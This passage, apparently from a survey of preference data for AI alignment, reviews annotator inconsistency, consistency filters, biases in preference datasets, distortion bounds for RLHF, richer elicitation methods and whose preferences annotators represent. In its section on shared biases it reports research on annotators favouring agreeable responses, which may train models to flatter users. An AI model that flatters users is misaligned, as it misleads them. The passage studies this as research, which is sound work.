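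The researchers looked for evidence in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies out of 100. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful it would be to answer a request, using a similar scale. The researchers found pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and they counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). A wider count in an appendix puts PRISM's rate at about 55%, so the estimate depends heavily on which pairs qualify.

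In 44 of PRISM's inconsistent cases, the person had scored the same reply from the same model more than once. The researchers classified 57% of these as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as measurement artifacts, and the one remaining case as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A third gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's words.

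These percentages describe only answers the researchers had already found inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset. The classification relied on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable view about the content. A score may also depend on what else the person had just read, since an ordinary greeting could seem worse after a better one.

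Inconsistent judgments of harm are more worrying for developers than inconsistent scores for greetings. PluriHarms identified three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. An annotator's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. However, three pairs are very few, and a single researcher judged the requests in each pair to be equivalent.

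Carelessness could explain many of these results. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. This makes inattention alone a less likely explanation, but a person can pass an attention check and stop concentrating an hour later.

### Whom a consistency filter removes

If inconsistent answers contain little information, a developer might remove the people who give them. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with PluriHarms to get their figure of 18.6% of harm verdicts flipped. In their simulation, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and recorded whether most of them rated it as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Since both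 changes flipped some verdicts, many of these prompts may have been close calls.

The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the less consistent half. This gap is described in the abstract as a shift of more than 13 points in mean ratings due to filtering. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by half the gap, or 6.6 points.

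Consistency and strictness went together closely, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the pooled ratings more permissive and doesn't simply add random noise. There is another possible explanation, which depends on how they measured inconsistency. They didn't use repeated questions for this part. Instead they grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

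$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of as many of their ratings drawn at random}}.$$

Someone who rates every prompt about self-harm at 90 and every prompt about privacy at 10 has an inconsistency of zero, because their ratings don't vary within a theme. Someone else might judge each request by its apparent purpose, and rate half the prompts in every theme at 90 and half at 10. This person might give exactly the same scores a year later, but their inconsistency is about 1, because their ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret an inconsistency of about 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

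A filter based on this measure could therefore remove people who judge case by case and keep those who condemn whole topics. That alone could make the remaining ratings stricter, even if everyone had settled views.

The filter doesn't appear to exclude any demographic group disproportionately. Among 97 annotators, characteristics such as age, sex, race, income and politics explained very little of the variation in inconsistency, although the sample was too small to rule out minor effects. But the filter does remove permissive opinions disproportionately, and a model trained on the remaining ratings would probably refuse more requests. Xu and colleagues argue that developers should preserve legitimate disagreement for its own sake. That would mean discarding ratings only when there is better evidence of error than an unusual pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would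 improve reward models.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

Repeated questions are a better test of consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. With 20 repeated comparisons, someone who flips a coin has a 2% chance of matching at least 15 of their earlier answers, while someone who gives the same answer 90% of the time has a 99% chance.

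Repetition alone can't distinguish people who didn't read from people who read carefully and had no settled view. A developer could separate these groups by also varying what annotators have to gain:

| Cause | When the same question comes up again | When careful work pays better | When the answers no longer affect the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Mostly the same answer | Little change | More truthful answers |
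| Guessing | Often a different answer | More consistent answers | Little change |
| No settled preference | Often a different answer, especially after rewording | Little change | Little change |
| A bias that annotators share | Mostly the same answer | Little change | Little change |

Real annotators won't fit one row exactly. Someone with a weak preference may become more consistent if better pay leads them to think longer, and someone who is guessing may always click the same side out of habit. The experiment would still show which remedy is worth paying for, as long as the developer assigned annotators to conditions at random.

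Existing studies leave unclear how much of the inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms would disappear if annotators had a better reason to concentrate, because they cover only parts of the question. Cen and colleagues varied what participants stood to gain. Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed data others had collected, so they couldn't vary the pay. *Golden Questions* offered everyone the same bonus.

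### Biases that annotators share

Annotators can be honest, careful and consistent and still favor answers for reasons that a developer wouldn't want the model to learn. A common worry is that they like being agreed with, so that training teaches models to flatter people. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this tendency in three datasets of human choices. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user, and its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched those of most human labelers on 92% of 299 test items. The researchers then calculated how often people chose the more agreeable response, minus how often they chose the less agreeable one:

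| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap, in points | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreeable responses is modest, and in all three datasets the chosen and rejected responses were most often equally agreeable. Much of this preference also occurs where agreement is appropriate, since a model should agree with a user who has the facts right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people strongly preferred agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships.

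Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because they put people in different roles. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF judged responses as if they had written the requests, and people in five countries compared answers for Community Alignment, a study of diverse values. An Arena voter who wants to hear that he was right in a quarrel may be reporting his preference truthfully. Better incentives for honesty won't help the developer decide whether to satisfy that preference.

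Ferrara and colleagues offer a way to train on biased choices without learning the bias. Their method, bias-adjusted direct preference optimization (BA-DPO), gives annotator $k$ a bias $b_k$ towards some attribute that the developer has named, such as length. The probability that this annotator chooses response $y_1$ over $y_2$ is then

$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + b_k\big[g(x,y_1) - g(x,y_2)\big]\Big),$$

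where $g$ is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Training estimates the biases along with the policy. If an annotator who favors long answers chooses a long one, the choice counts for less. If she chooses a short one, it counts for more.

The researchers first tested this on data with biases they had deliberately added. They signed responses with first names that suggest a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators who tended to favor certain names. Ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) raised the probability of a favored signature from about 0.5 to 0.96, and BA-DPO removed 81–95% of this shift. On MultiPref, which uses real annotators, BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length that ordinary training produced. The judged quality of the answers did not fall in either case.

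The method alone can't determine how much of a shared taste is bias. Suppose two responses are equally good except that one is longer, and Ann picks the longer one 82% of the time while Ben picks it 62% of the time. These rates fit equally well if length is worth 0 and their biases are 1.5 and 0.5, or if length is worth 1 and their biases are 0.5 and −0.5. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, in general, when enough annotators have judged the same comparisons, the data determine the differences between their biases but not the average bias.

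The developer therefore has to choose that level, and the choice can matter a lot. With $\beta = 0.1$, counting 0.3 of the shared taste for length as real quality makes the odds of a long answer about 20 times higher. By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute as common as it was in the starting model, but the developer can set a different target. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of target "a normative decision", and say the same about deciding which responses count as having the attribute.

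Most people would agree that a name suggesting someone's race shouldn't affect the score of an answer. It is less clear whether length should, because some people want the extra detail. Agreement with the user is harder still, because a developer who treated all such agreement as a bias would also discount the choices of people who rightly preferred an answer that confirmed a true statement. The developer could instead count only agreement with false or unfounded claims as a bias, but somebody would then have to judge which claims those are.

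## How much to ask of each annotator

Even honest, careful and unbiased annotators may not tell a developer enough, because a comparison records which response someone prefers but not how strongly, and welfare depends on both.

Suppose that in one population everybody is indifferent between responses A and B. Each response wins half the time, and the average difference in reward is 0. In another population, 32.4% of people prefer A by 4 and 67.6% prefer B by 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's supporters choose A 98.2% of the time and B's supporters choose it 26.9% of the time, so A wins

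$$0.324\times 0.982 + 0.676\times 0.269 = 0.50$$

of its comparisons, again half. But A's average reward is now higher than B's by $0.324\times 4 - 0.676\times 1 = 0.62$. If each person answers once, no number of comparisons will tell the developer which population this is.

The cause is the shape of the logistic function. A preference of strength 1 raises the probability that a person chooses their favorite to 23 percentage points above chance. A preference of strength 4 raises it to 48 points above chance, only about twice as much. Halpern and colleagues explain that comparisons would reliably reveal welfare only if the probability of choosing a response rose linearly with the difference in reward. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) construct an example in which people have real preferences, but their pooled, anonymous comparisons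 look exactly like those of people who have none.

A "no preference" button would help with this example, since only the indifferent population would use it much. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, indifference hidden by a forced choice, or both. But a button can't measure how strong the remaining preferences are, and people use it unevenly. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where annotators judged aesthetic quality, some never declared a tie and one did so in 25.7% of comparisons.

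### How much welfare comparisons can lose

A developer who can't find the best policy might still find a fairly good one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how far short it can fall. They assume that everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that person $i$ chooses response $y$ over $z$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\eta\,[r_i(y)-r_i(z)]\big).$$

The number $\eta$ (eta) describes how closely choices follow rewards. Someone who values $y$ at 1 and $z$ at 0 still picks $z$ 27% of the time when $\eta$ is 1, but almost never when $\eta$ is 10. Small values keep choice probabilities on the nearly straight part of the logistic curve, where they reflect well how strong a preference is. With large values, most choices reveal only which response a person prefers.

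The distortion of a training method $f$ is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable welfare and the welfare that the method achieves:

$$\mathrm{dist}(f) = \sup_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\max_{\pi} W(\pi)}{W(\pi_f)}.$$

Here $W$ is average reward and $\pi_f$ is the policy the method produces from unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means people may get only half the welfare they could have had.

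The example from the start of this section shows why some distortion is unavoidable. Divide its rewards by 4 so that they fit the scale, which makes $\eta$ equal to 4, and suppose there are 100 responses instead of two. A minority of 32.4% values A at 1 and everything else at 0. Everybody else values A at 0 and every other response at 0.25. All pairs of responses split 50/50, so a developer with one comparison per person can find A only by luck. A would give an average reward of 0.324, while any other response gives 0.169. If the majority's preferences are weaker and the minority is smaller to match, the ratio approaches

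$$\frac{\eta}{4\,\big(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12\big)},$$

which is 2.07 for $\eta = 4$ and about $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large.

Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent, achieves exactly this limit. The proof is short. For any two responses,

$$P(y\succ z)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,W(y) - \big(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12\big)\,W(z).$$

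The first coefficient is the slope of the choice curve at its steepest point, and the second is the curve's average slope between reward differences of 0 and 1. If $y$ is drawn from the Nash policy and $z$ from the policy with the highest welfare, the left side is at least zero on average, because the Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any opponent. Rearranging the right side then gives the bound.

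Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, ordinary training picks the response with the highest Borda score. It compares that response with the best one only through their records against other responses, so the proof must use the inequality twice, which squares the bound. Gölz and colleagues also prove that the distortion of ordinary training is at least about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large, so its exact growth lies somewhere between $\eta$ and $\eta^2$.

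| $\eta$ | Chance that someone picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion, which Nash learning achieves | Upper bound for ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

If people's choices are as noisy as in the top row, the developer loses little by using either method. The bounds also apply to Chatbot Arena, which fits the same Bradley–Terry model. When $\eta$ is large, another language model on its list could be about $\eta$ times as useful to the average user as the one ranked first.

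Ordinary training can do much worse when the policy has to stay close to the starting model, because its distortion can then grow exponentially with $\eta$. For example, suppose $\eta$ is 10 and one person in 5,000 values B at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. C wins nearly all its comparisons, but B beats it about 245 times in a million and A only 223 times, because the few people who value B almost always prefer it to C. If almost every comparison includes C, the reward model therefore ranks B above A. Suppose also that the starting model writes A and B equally often and virtually never writes C. Training can then do little except shift probability between A and B, and it shifts it toward B. B's average reward is 0.0002, about 500 times less than A's.

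This result depends on comparing responses very different from those the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly ordinary training can do when the compared responses match the starting model's, but their bound for Nash learning holds either way. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) focus on the same mismatch and study a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards. They call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in their subtitle. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.

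### Two answers from one person

Collecting more answers from each person doesn't help a method that treats every comparison separately. Gölz and colleagues prove that their lower bound still applies to ordinary training and to Nash learning. But they note that a more complex method might be able to use information about which answers came from the same person.

Suppose half of a population wants formal replies, half wants casual ones, and nobody cares about length. In a second population, half want long replies, half want short ones, and nobody cares about formality. A comparison between a formal, long reply and a casual, short one splits both populations 50/50, and so does a comparison between a formal, short reply and a casual, long one. But if each person answers both questions, the developer can see which feature divides people, because those who care about formality choose the formal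 reply twice or the casual reply twice, while those who care about length choose one of each.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove that two comparisons per person can reveal the whole distribution of preferences. They assume that rewards are a weighted sum of known features, that the developer can construct a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction, and that each person's list of weights $\theta$ has length 1. A single comparison from each person already identifies the population's average weights:

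$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{c_d}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[Q(q)\,q\big].$$

Here $q$ is a random direction in which two responses differ, $Q(q)$ is the share of people who prefer the response further in that direction, and $c_d$ is a constant that depends only on the number of features. The formula works because the directions one person favors average to a vector pointing along that person's $\theta$.

The average weights are enough to find the response with the highest welfare. This doesn't contradict the example of A and B, because giving everyone weights of the same length rules out some people caring more than others. If A's and B's supporters count equally, B has the higher welfare because it has more supporters. Ge and colleagues therefore treat everyone's preferences as equally strong by convention, and have not found a way to measure their strength.

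Two comparisons from each annotator are enough to determine how far people differ from the average, along with every finer detail of the distribution. One is too few, as the example of formality and length shows. Single answers identify the average of any quantity that changes sign when a person's preferences reverse. Quantities that stay the same, such as the square of a weight, can be built from products of two quantities that change sign, and two answers from the same person identify the average of such a product. In practice, estimating finer details requires answers from many more people.

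Knowing the distribution lets a developer pursue goals other than the highest average. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2. One goal that Ge and colleagues consider subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. With a multiple of 0.5, the first response scores 2 and the second scores 1.5, so a developer with this goal would choose the first.

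Developers would need to record which answers came from the same person, and Ge and colleagues say datasets typically omit this. They would also need many annotators. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors, who each ranked responses to hundreds of prompts. That is plenty of data per person, but 40 people can't show how preferences vary across a large population.

### Choosing the best of three

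A developer can also show annotators three responses at once and ask for the best. Unlike pairwise comparisons, this shows which preferences go together. Suppose A and A′ are paraphrases, B is a different answer, and annotators split 50/50 on each pair. If people who like A nearly always like A′ too, B wins about half of the three-way choices, and A and A′ share the rest. If people's tastes for the three responses are unrelated, each wins a third.

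In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) assume that people's rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution. They prove that pairwise choices are then consistent with infinitely many patterns of correlation among these rewards, while best-of-three choices identify the averages and the correlations, apart from the overall scale and any amount that a person adds to every response's reward. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, Chidambaram and colleagues also recommend three-way questions for direct preference optimization when the developer doesn't know which group each annotator belongs to.

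The result doesn't solve the problem of A and B, because it assumes a normal distribution, under which the problem can't occur. A normal distribution is symmetric, so the response that most people prefer always has the higher average reward, and a small group with strong preferences can't outweigh a large group with mild ones. Best-of-three questions are more useful for predicting one person's tastes or choosing a varied set of responses.

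Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested this by using their model to predict a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others. On artificial data with strong correlations, training the model on best-of-three choices gave 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for training it on pairs. The gains on real data were much smaller. On one set of Netflix ratings, accuracy rose from 56% to 61%, but a standard model that ignores correlations also reached 61%. Accounting for correlations made a clearer difference to a two-item sushi menu. The standard model chose fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which tend to please the same people, while the best-of-three model replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin.

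### What hesitation reveals

People may decide faster when their preferences are stronger. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, which *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies to preference training. While a person compares $y_1$ with $y_0$, a running total of evidence starts at 0 and moves at random, with an average speed equal to the difference in reward, $v = r(y_1)-r(y_0)$. The person chooses $y_1$ if the total reaches 1/2 and $y_0$ if it reaches −1/2. The probability of choosing $y_1$ is then $\sigma(v)$, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the average time $t$ satisfies

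$$v = \frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)-\tfrac12}{\mathbb{E}[t]}.$$

| Difference in reward | Chance of choosing the favorite | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.12 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.06 |

The units of time are arbitrary. When the difference grows from 4 to 8, the choices hardly change but the decision time halves. Decision times would also distinguish the two original populations. When everyone is indifferent, people take 0.25 on average whichever response they choose. When A has a few strong supporters and B has many mild ones, those who choose A take 0.16 on average and those who choose B take 0.23.

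Applying the formula to the whole population would give an estimate of 0 instead of 0.62, because A wins half the time. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) presents an estimator that recovers the population's average preference from anonymous choices and response times. It can be used without knowing how much evidence people require before deciding, as long as everyone requires the same amount.

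Response times can also make learning more efficient. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) finds that, for linear rewards, the error of ordinary preference learning grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially when response times are used.

Their experiments used images, which people can take in at a glance. Most of the time spent comparing two long texts goes to reading, so a slow reader could look like someone with weak preferences. Echenique and colleagues say that standard datasets for training language models don't yet include response times, although recording them would take little effort.

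### Room to exaggerate

The simplest way to measure how strongly annotators prefer a response is to ask them. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 already contain enough information to separate slight preferences from significant ones. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that in about 39% of MultiPref's comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2's, annotators favored different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes earlier work that used such ratings in training, by giving strong preferences more weight or requiring a larger difference in reward for them.

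Even honest ratings are hard to compare across annotators. The annotators in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* also scored items from 1 to 5, and the share of extreme scores ranged from 10% for one person to 81% for another. A developer can rescale everyone's scores to have the same spread, but that also removes any real difference in how much people care.

Dishonest ratings are a bigger problem. If the developer adds up the strengths that people state, honest ratings in the example favor A by 0.62 per person. Each of B's supporters can help B by stating a preference of 4 instead of 1, and B wins if 31% of them do so. If they all do, the result is the same as a majority vote, so the developer gains nothing by asking about strength.

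Asking annotators how strongly they prefer an answer can also produce a worse result than asking only which answer they prefer. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 1 and 40% prefer B by 1. A majority vote correctly picks A. If only B's supporters exaggerate, each claiming a preference of 4, B wins by 1.6 to 0.6.

With two responses to choose between, a strategyproof rule has to ignore how strongly people prefer one over the other, as the median does, unless the developer charges people for their influence.

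Annotators can also exaggerate somewhat in plain comparisons. B's supporters in the example choose B only 73% of the time when they answer truthfully. If they always chose B, its share would rise from 50% to 68%. But each answer still counts as one choice, whereas a strength rating can multiply an answer's weight.

Linking two answers from each person doesn't require anyone to state how strong their preference is. But someone can still answer as if they had different tastes. Giving everyone weights of the same length doesn't prevent this, as the earlier example of two annotators with rescaled weights showed.

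Annotators can fake response times by clicking quickly. A stakeholder with a preference of 1 who always picks her favorite in 0.12 units of time would look like someone with a preference of about 4. A hired worker who clicks without reading would also seem to have strong preferences. The drift-diffusion model leaves out both kinds of behavior because it treats response time as a by-product of honest thought. The best evidence that people would manipulate their response times is indirect. In Cen and colleagues' study, listeners changed how they used a music player according to what they thought its algorithm measured. Developers could hide the fact that they time responses, but Conitzer and colleagues decline to rely on that kind of protection.

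### Measuring the net gain

Researchers could measure how much of the benefit of richer questions remains when annotators exaggerate. They could form groups of about ten people and give each group one shared model to use for a week, so that every member has a stake and some influence. Each group would answer one kind of question, assigned at random: plain comparisons, linked pairs of comparisons, best-of-three choices, comparisons with a stated strength, or timed comparisons. The researchers would explain how the answers determine which of several candidate models the group gets. Other groups would answer the same questions knowing that their answers had no effect, and the researchers would calculate which model those answers would have selected.

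The researchers would also need to know how much each person really values each model. After trying all the candidates, each person could state how many extra minutes they would work to use one model instead of another for a further week. The researchers would then draw a number of minutes at random. Anyone who offered at least that many would work the number drawn and get the model they prefer. Overstating could only commit a person to more work than the model is worth to them, and their answer wouldn't affect which model anyone else gets.

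The net gain from a richer question, such as how strongly an annotator prefers a response, is the average value of the models it selects when annotators have a stake in the result, minus the average value of those selected by plain comparisons with the same stake. Comparing groups with and without a stake would show how much exaggeration reduces the value of the selected models. If stated preference strengths helped only when annotators had no stake, developers could still collect them from hired workers, but would do better with plain comparisons on questions that annotators want to influence.

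## Whose preferences should count

A developer asks an annotator whether a chatbot's reply is offensive. The reply quotes a song lyric that contains a slur. The company's guidelines allow quotations from published songs, about 70% of the public would find the reply offensive, and the annotator herself doesn't mind it. She could honestly answer no based on the guidelines or her own view, or yes based on the public's view. Even if she is instructed to answer truthfully, she can't know which answer to give until she knows whose view the developer wants.

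Coyne separates three roles for annotators. In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. In the evidence role, they help the designers find something out, either a fact or what the community thinks. In the authority role, they have a right to help decide how the model behaves because they represent the public. Coyne finds all three roles in the research literature, usually without any explanation of which one applies.

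### What each role requires

| Role | A truthful answer states | Whom to recruit | Gold labels and agreement checks | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designers would say | People who judge as the designers do | Both make sense | Majority vote |
| Evidence about facts | What the annotator believes is true | People who know the subject | Agreement is informative, and gold labels are too if someone has established the answer independently | Majority vote, or more weight for experts |
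| Evidence about the community | What the annotator thinks most people believe, or her own view as one of a sample | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Neither makes sense | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | What the annotator wants the model to do | A random, representative sample | Neither makes sense | A rule that people on the losing side can accept |

The wording of the question should match the annotators' role. For the extension role, Coyne suggests asking which response best fits company policy. For evidence about the community, the suggested question is whether most people would find a response offensive, and for authority, it is whether the system should be able to produce that response.

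When annotators' job is to extend the designers' judgment, an annotator who disagrees with the designers is wrong, and they can overrule her. Ouyang and colleagues took this approach in 2022, saying openly that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences as researchers. They wrote the instructions, answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Such screening is good practice for extending the designers' judgment, but in a sample of the public it would remove the people whose views the designers most need to hear.

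Majority voting works well for factual questions because it cancels out independent errors. If five annotators each have a 70% chance of being right about a medicine's dose, their majority is right 84% of the time. One pharmacist who is right 95% of the time is better, so expertise matters more here than representativeness. More votes can make the majority less accurate when a misconception is common. If each annotator has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 101 annotators is right about 2% of the time.

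The same vote also discards information a developer needs about how divided a community is. If 70% of people find the song lyric offensive, the majority of 101 annotators will almost always call it offensive, and the record will look the same as if everybody had objected. An accurate sample of a divided public must disagree, so low agreement among annotators is not a sign of poor work in this case.

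Recruiting a representative sample isn't always enough either. A random pool of 40 people, about the size of InstructGPT's, has a 67% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Coyne distinguishes representation, which means matching the population's proportions, from diversity, which means covering the differences within it. A developer needs representation to learn how common an opinion is, but needs diversity to learn what harm a response could do, because the people at risk may be the only ones who can foresee it.

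Authority is the hardest role to justify for annotators because nobody elected them. Few people would accept that a company hiring a stranger gives her a say over them. Coyne argues that a group of annotators can act as a "mini-legislature" if its members are a random or representative sample and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. One objection is that people who answer to a company can't have authority over it. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then respect their decisions. But a government usually has to change the law to get rid of such an agency, while a company can just stop consulting its annotators.

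The annotators' role also determines which remedies for misreporting make sense. A bonus for matching gold labels rewards truthful answers under extension, but it rewards representatives for voting as the company wishes. Agreement bonuses have the same fault wherever annotators are supposed to state their own tastes. Strategyproof rules and charges for influence are designed for people who have a right to pursue what they want. A developer can discard reports that look dishonest if it treats them only as evidence, but it needs a better reason to disregard a vote if it has given annotators authority.

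### When the roles get mixed up

Many instructions don't specify what role annotators should take. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't say whose idea of harm to use. Coyne calls the result fragmentation and suggests it may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

Suppose a third of annotators judge the song lyric by the guidelines and say it is fine, a third call it offensive because they think most people would object, and a third give their own reaction. If the last group splits the same way as the public, 57% of all answers call the reply offensive. That figure doesn't match the guidelines, the public's opinion or anything else the developer might want to know. Hiring more annotators would only make the same figure more precise.

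A developer can also take steps that undermine each other, such as recruiting people from many backgrounds and then training only on the majority's answer. Coyne is most critical of developers who describe annotators as independent experts or representatives while keeping control of the results. That description can appear to shift responsibility for a harmful model onto people who had little power over it.

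### A separate process for each kind of question

Coyne recommends that developers split annotation into separate dimensions and run a different process for each. Designers would mostly decide the style, since the product is theirs. People with relevant knowledge would judge factual accuracy, a representative sample would show what the community finds offensive, and representatives with real authority would decide how the model handles political controversy. Coyne cites one study in which training on judgments of separate aspects of a response worked better than training on overall judgments.

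The proposal would help with the song lyric, because each annotator would know which question she was answering. It is less clear who would decide which process should handle a question. Coyne's example of a political controversy is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Representatives shouldn't vote on who won, which is a matter of fact, but they could vote on whether the model should discuss elections at all, which is a matter of policy. However, a vote to refuse would keep a true answer from users as effectively as a vote to deny it, so assigning a question to a process can itself be a political decision.

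Splitting up decisions can also produce a combination that few people want. Suppose five representatives vote separately on whether a model may compare party platforms, criticize named politicians and write campaign slogans. Two want to allow all three. The other three each want to allow only one, and each chooses a different one. Each permission passes three to two. But if those three, a majority, care equally about each question, they would prefer a model that does none of these things to one that does all of them.

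Finally, somebody has to choose how much weight each score gets when the results are combined. Suppose reply A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for acceptability to the community, while reply B scores 0.7 and 0.8. A wins if accuracy counts for more than two thirds of the total, and B wins if it counts for less. Even if the scores were measured perfectly, the choice would still depend on the weight. Coyne acknowledges this problem and points out that ordinary training has it too, because a single reward already contains such weights without stating them. The question of who should set the weights can be put in the same terms, by asking whether they extend the designers' judgment, reflect evidence, or need authority.

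If representatives set the weights, they have a reason to exaggerate. Someone who wants reply A could claim that only accuracy matters. With two dimensions, there is only one weight to choose, and taking the median removes this incentive, as it did with the office thermostat. With more dimensions, raising one weight lowers the others, and the medians may not add up to 1. Coyne's proposal is an improvement because it makes the tradeoffs visible, but it doesn't solve the problem of honest reporting where representatives disagree most.

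### What developers and researchers have tried

Since InstructGPT, researchers and companies have consulted broader groups. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues published the PRISM dataset in 2024, and Community Alignment followed in 2025. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which members of the public proposed and voted on principles for an Anthropic model. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares people's judgments with the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues studied the reasons for those judgments in *CoVal* (2026).

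| Exercise | Who took part | How the organizers chose them | What happened to disagreement | Effect on a deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors | A screening test that included agreement with the researchers | Usually one person judged each comparison, and the reward model merged the results | Yes, OpenAI's customers used the models |
| PRISM | 1,500 people from 75 countries | Online, with samples matched to the census in Britain and the US | The dataset keeps each person's ratings | None directly, as it is a research dataset |
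| Community Alignment | More than 3,000 people | From five countries | The dataset keeps each person's choices | None directly, as it is a research dataset |
| *Collective Constitutional AI* | About 1,000 US adults | A sample meant to resemble the US population | Statements needed support from both of the main opinion groups | The trained model was experimental, but one principle later reached Claude |
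| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries | They had to be able to read English | Researchers looked for shared preferences, and the company reviewed proposals internally | Changes to the Model Spec, with no measured effect on a model |
| Hitzig and colleagues | The same participants, plus 297 new ones for a follow-up | As before, with the new group spread over 31 countries | One version keeps conflicting criteria and another removes them | None, as the researchers used the results to compare models |

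The research datasets preserve disagreement, so anyone who trains on them has to decide how to handle it. Even routine data cleaning can affect whose preferences count. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* analyzed Community Alignment, a dataset of more than 200,000 judgments, but included only the 2,387 annotators who had given at least 20 responses, which left out more than a fifth of the participants. That cutoff makes sense for estimating individual preferences, but it would be harder to defend if the participants were voting on a model's behavior.

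#### Writing a constitution in public

In Constitutional AI, a language model, instead of human annotators, judges responses by a set of written principles called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* lets the public help write those principles. Participants submitted statements on Polis, a website for large online discussions, and voted on one another's statements. The researchers turned the results into a constitution and trained a model on it. In Coyne's terms, the participants had some authority over the principles, and the language model extended their judgment to particular cases.

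*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says the public's model performed as well as the standard one or better, but objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, since principles that most participants chose would bind users who rejected them. The selection was more demanding than a simple majority because it multiplied the levels of support in each opinion group. If 90% of a group of 800 people and 20% of a group of 200 back a statement, it has 76% support overall but scores only 0.18. A statement with 65% support in each group scores 0.42. This protects a minority from principles it strongly opposes, though people who disagree with the final list are still bound by it.

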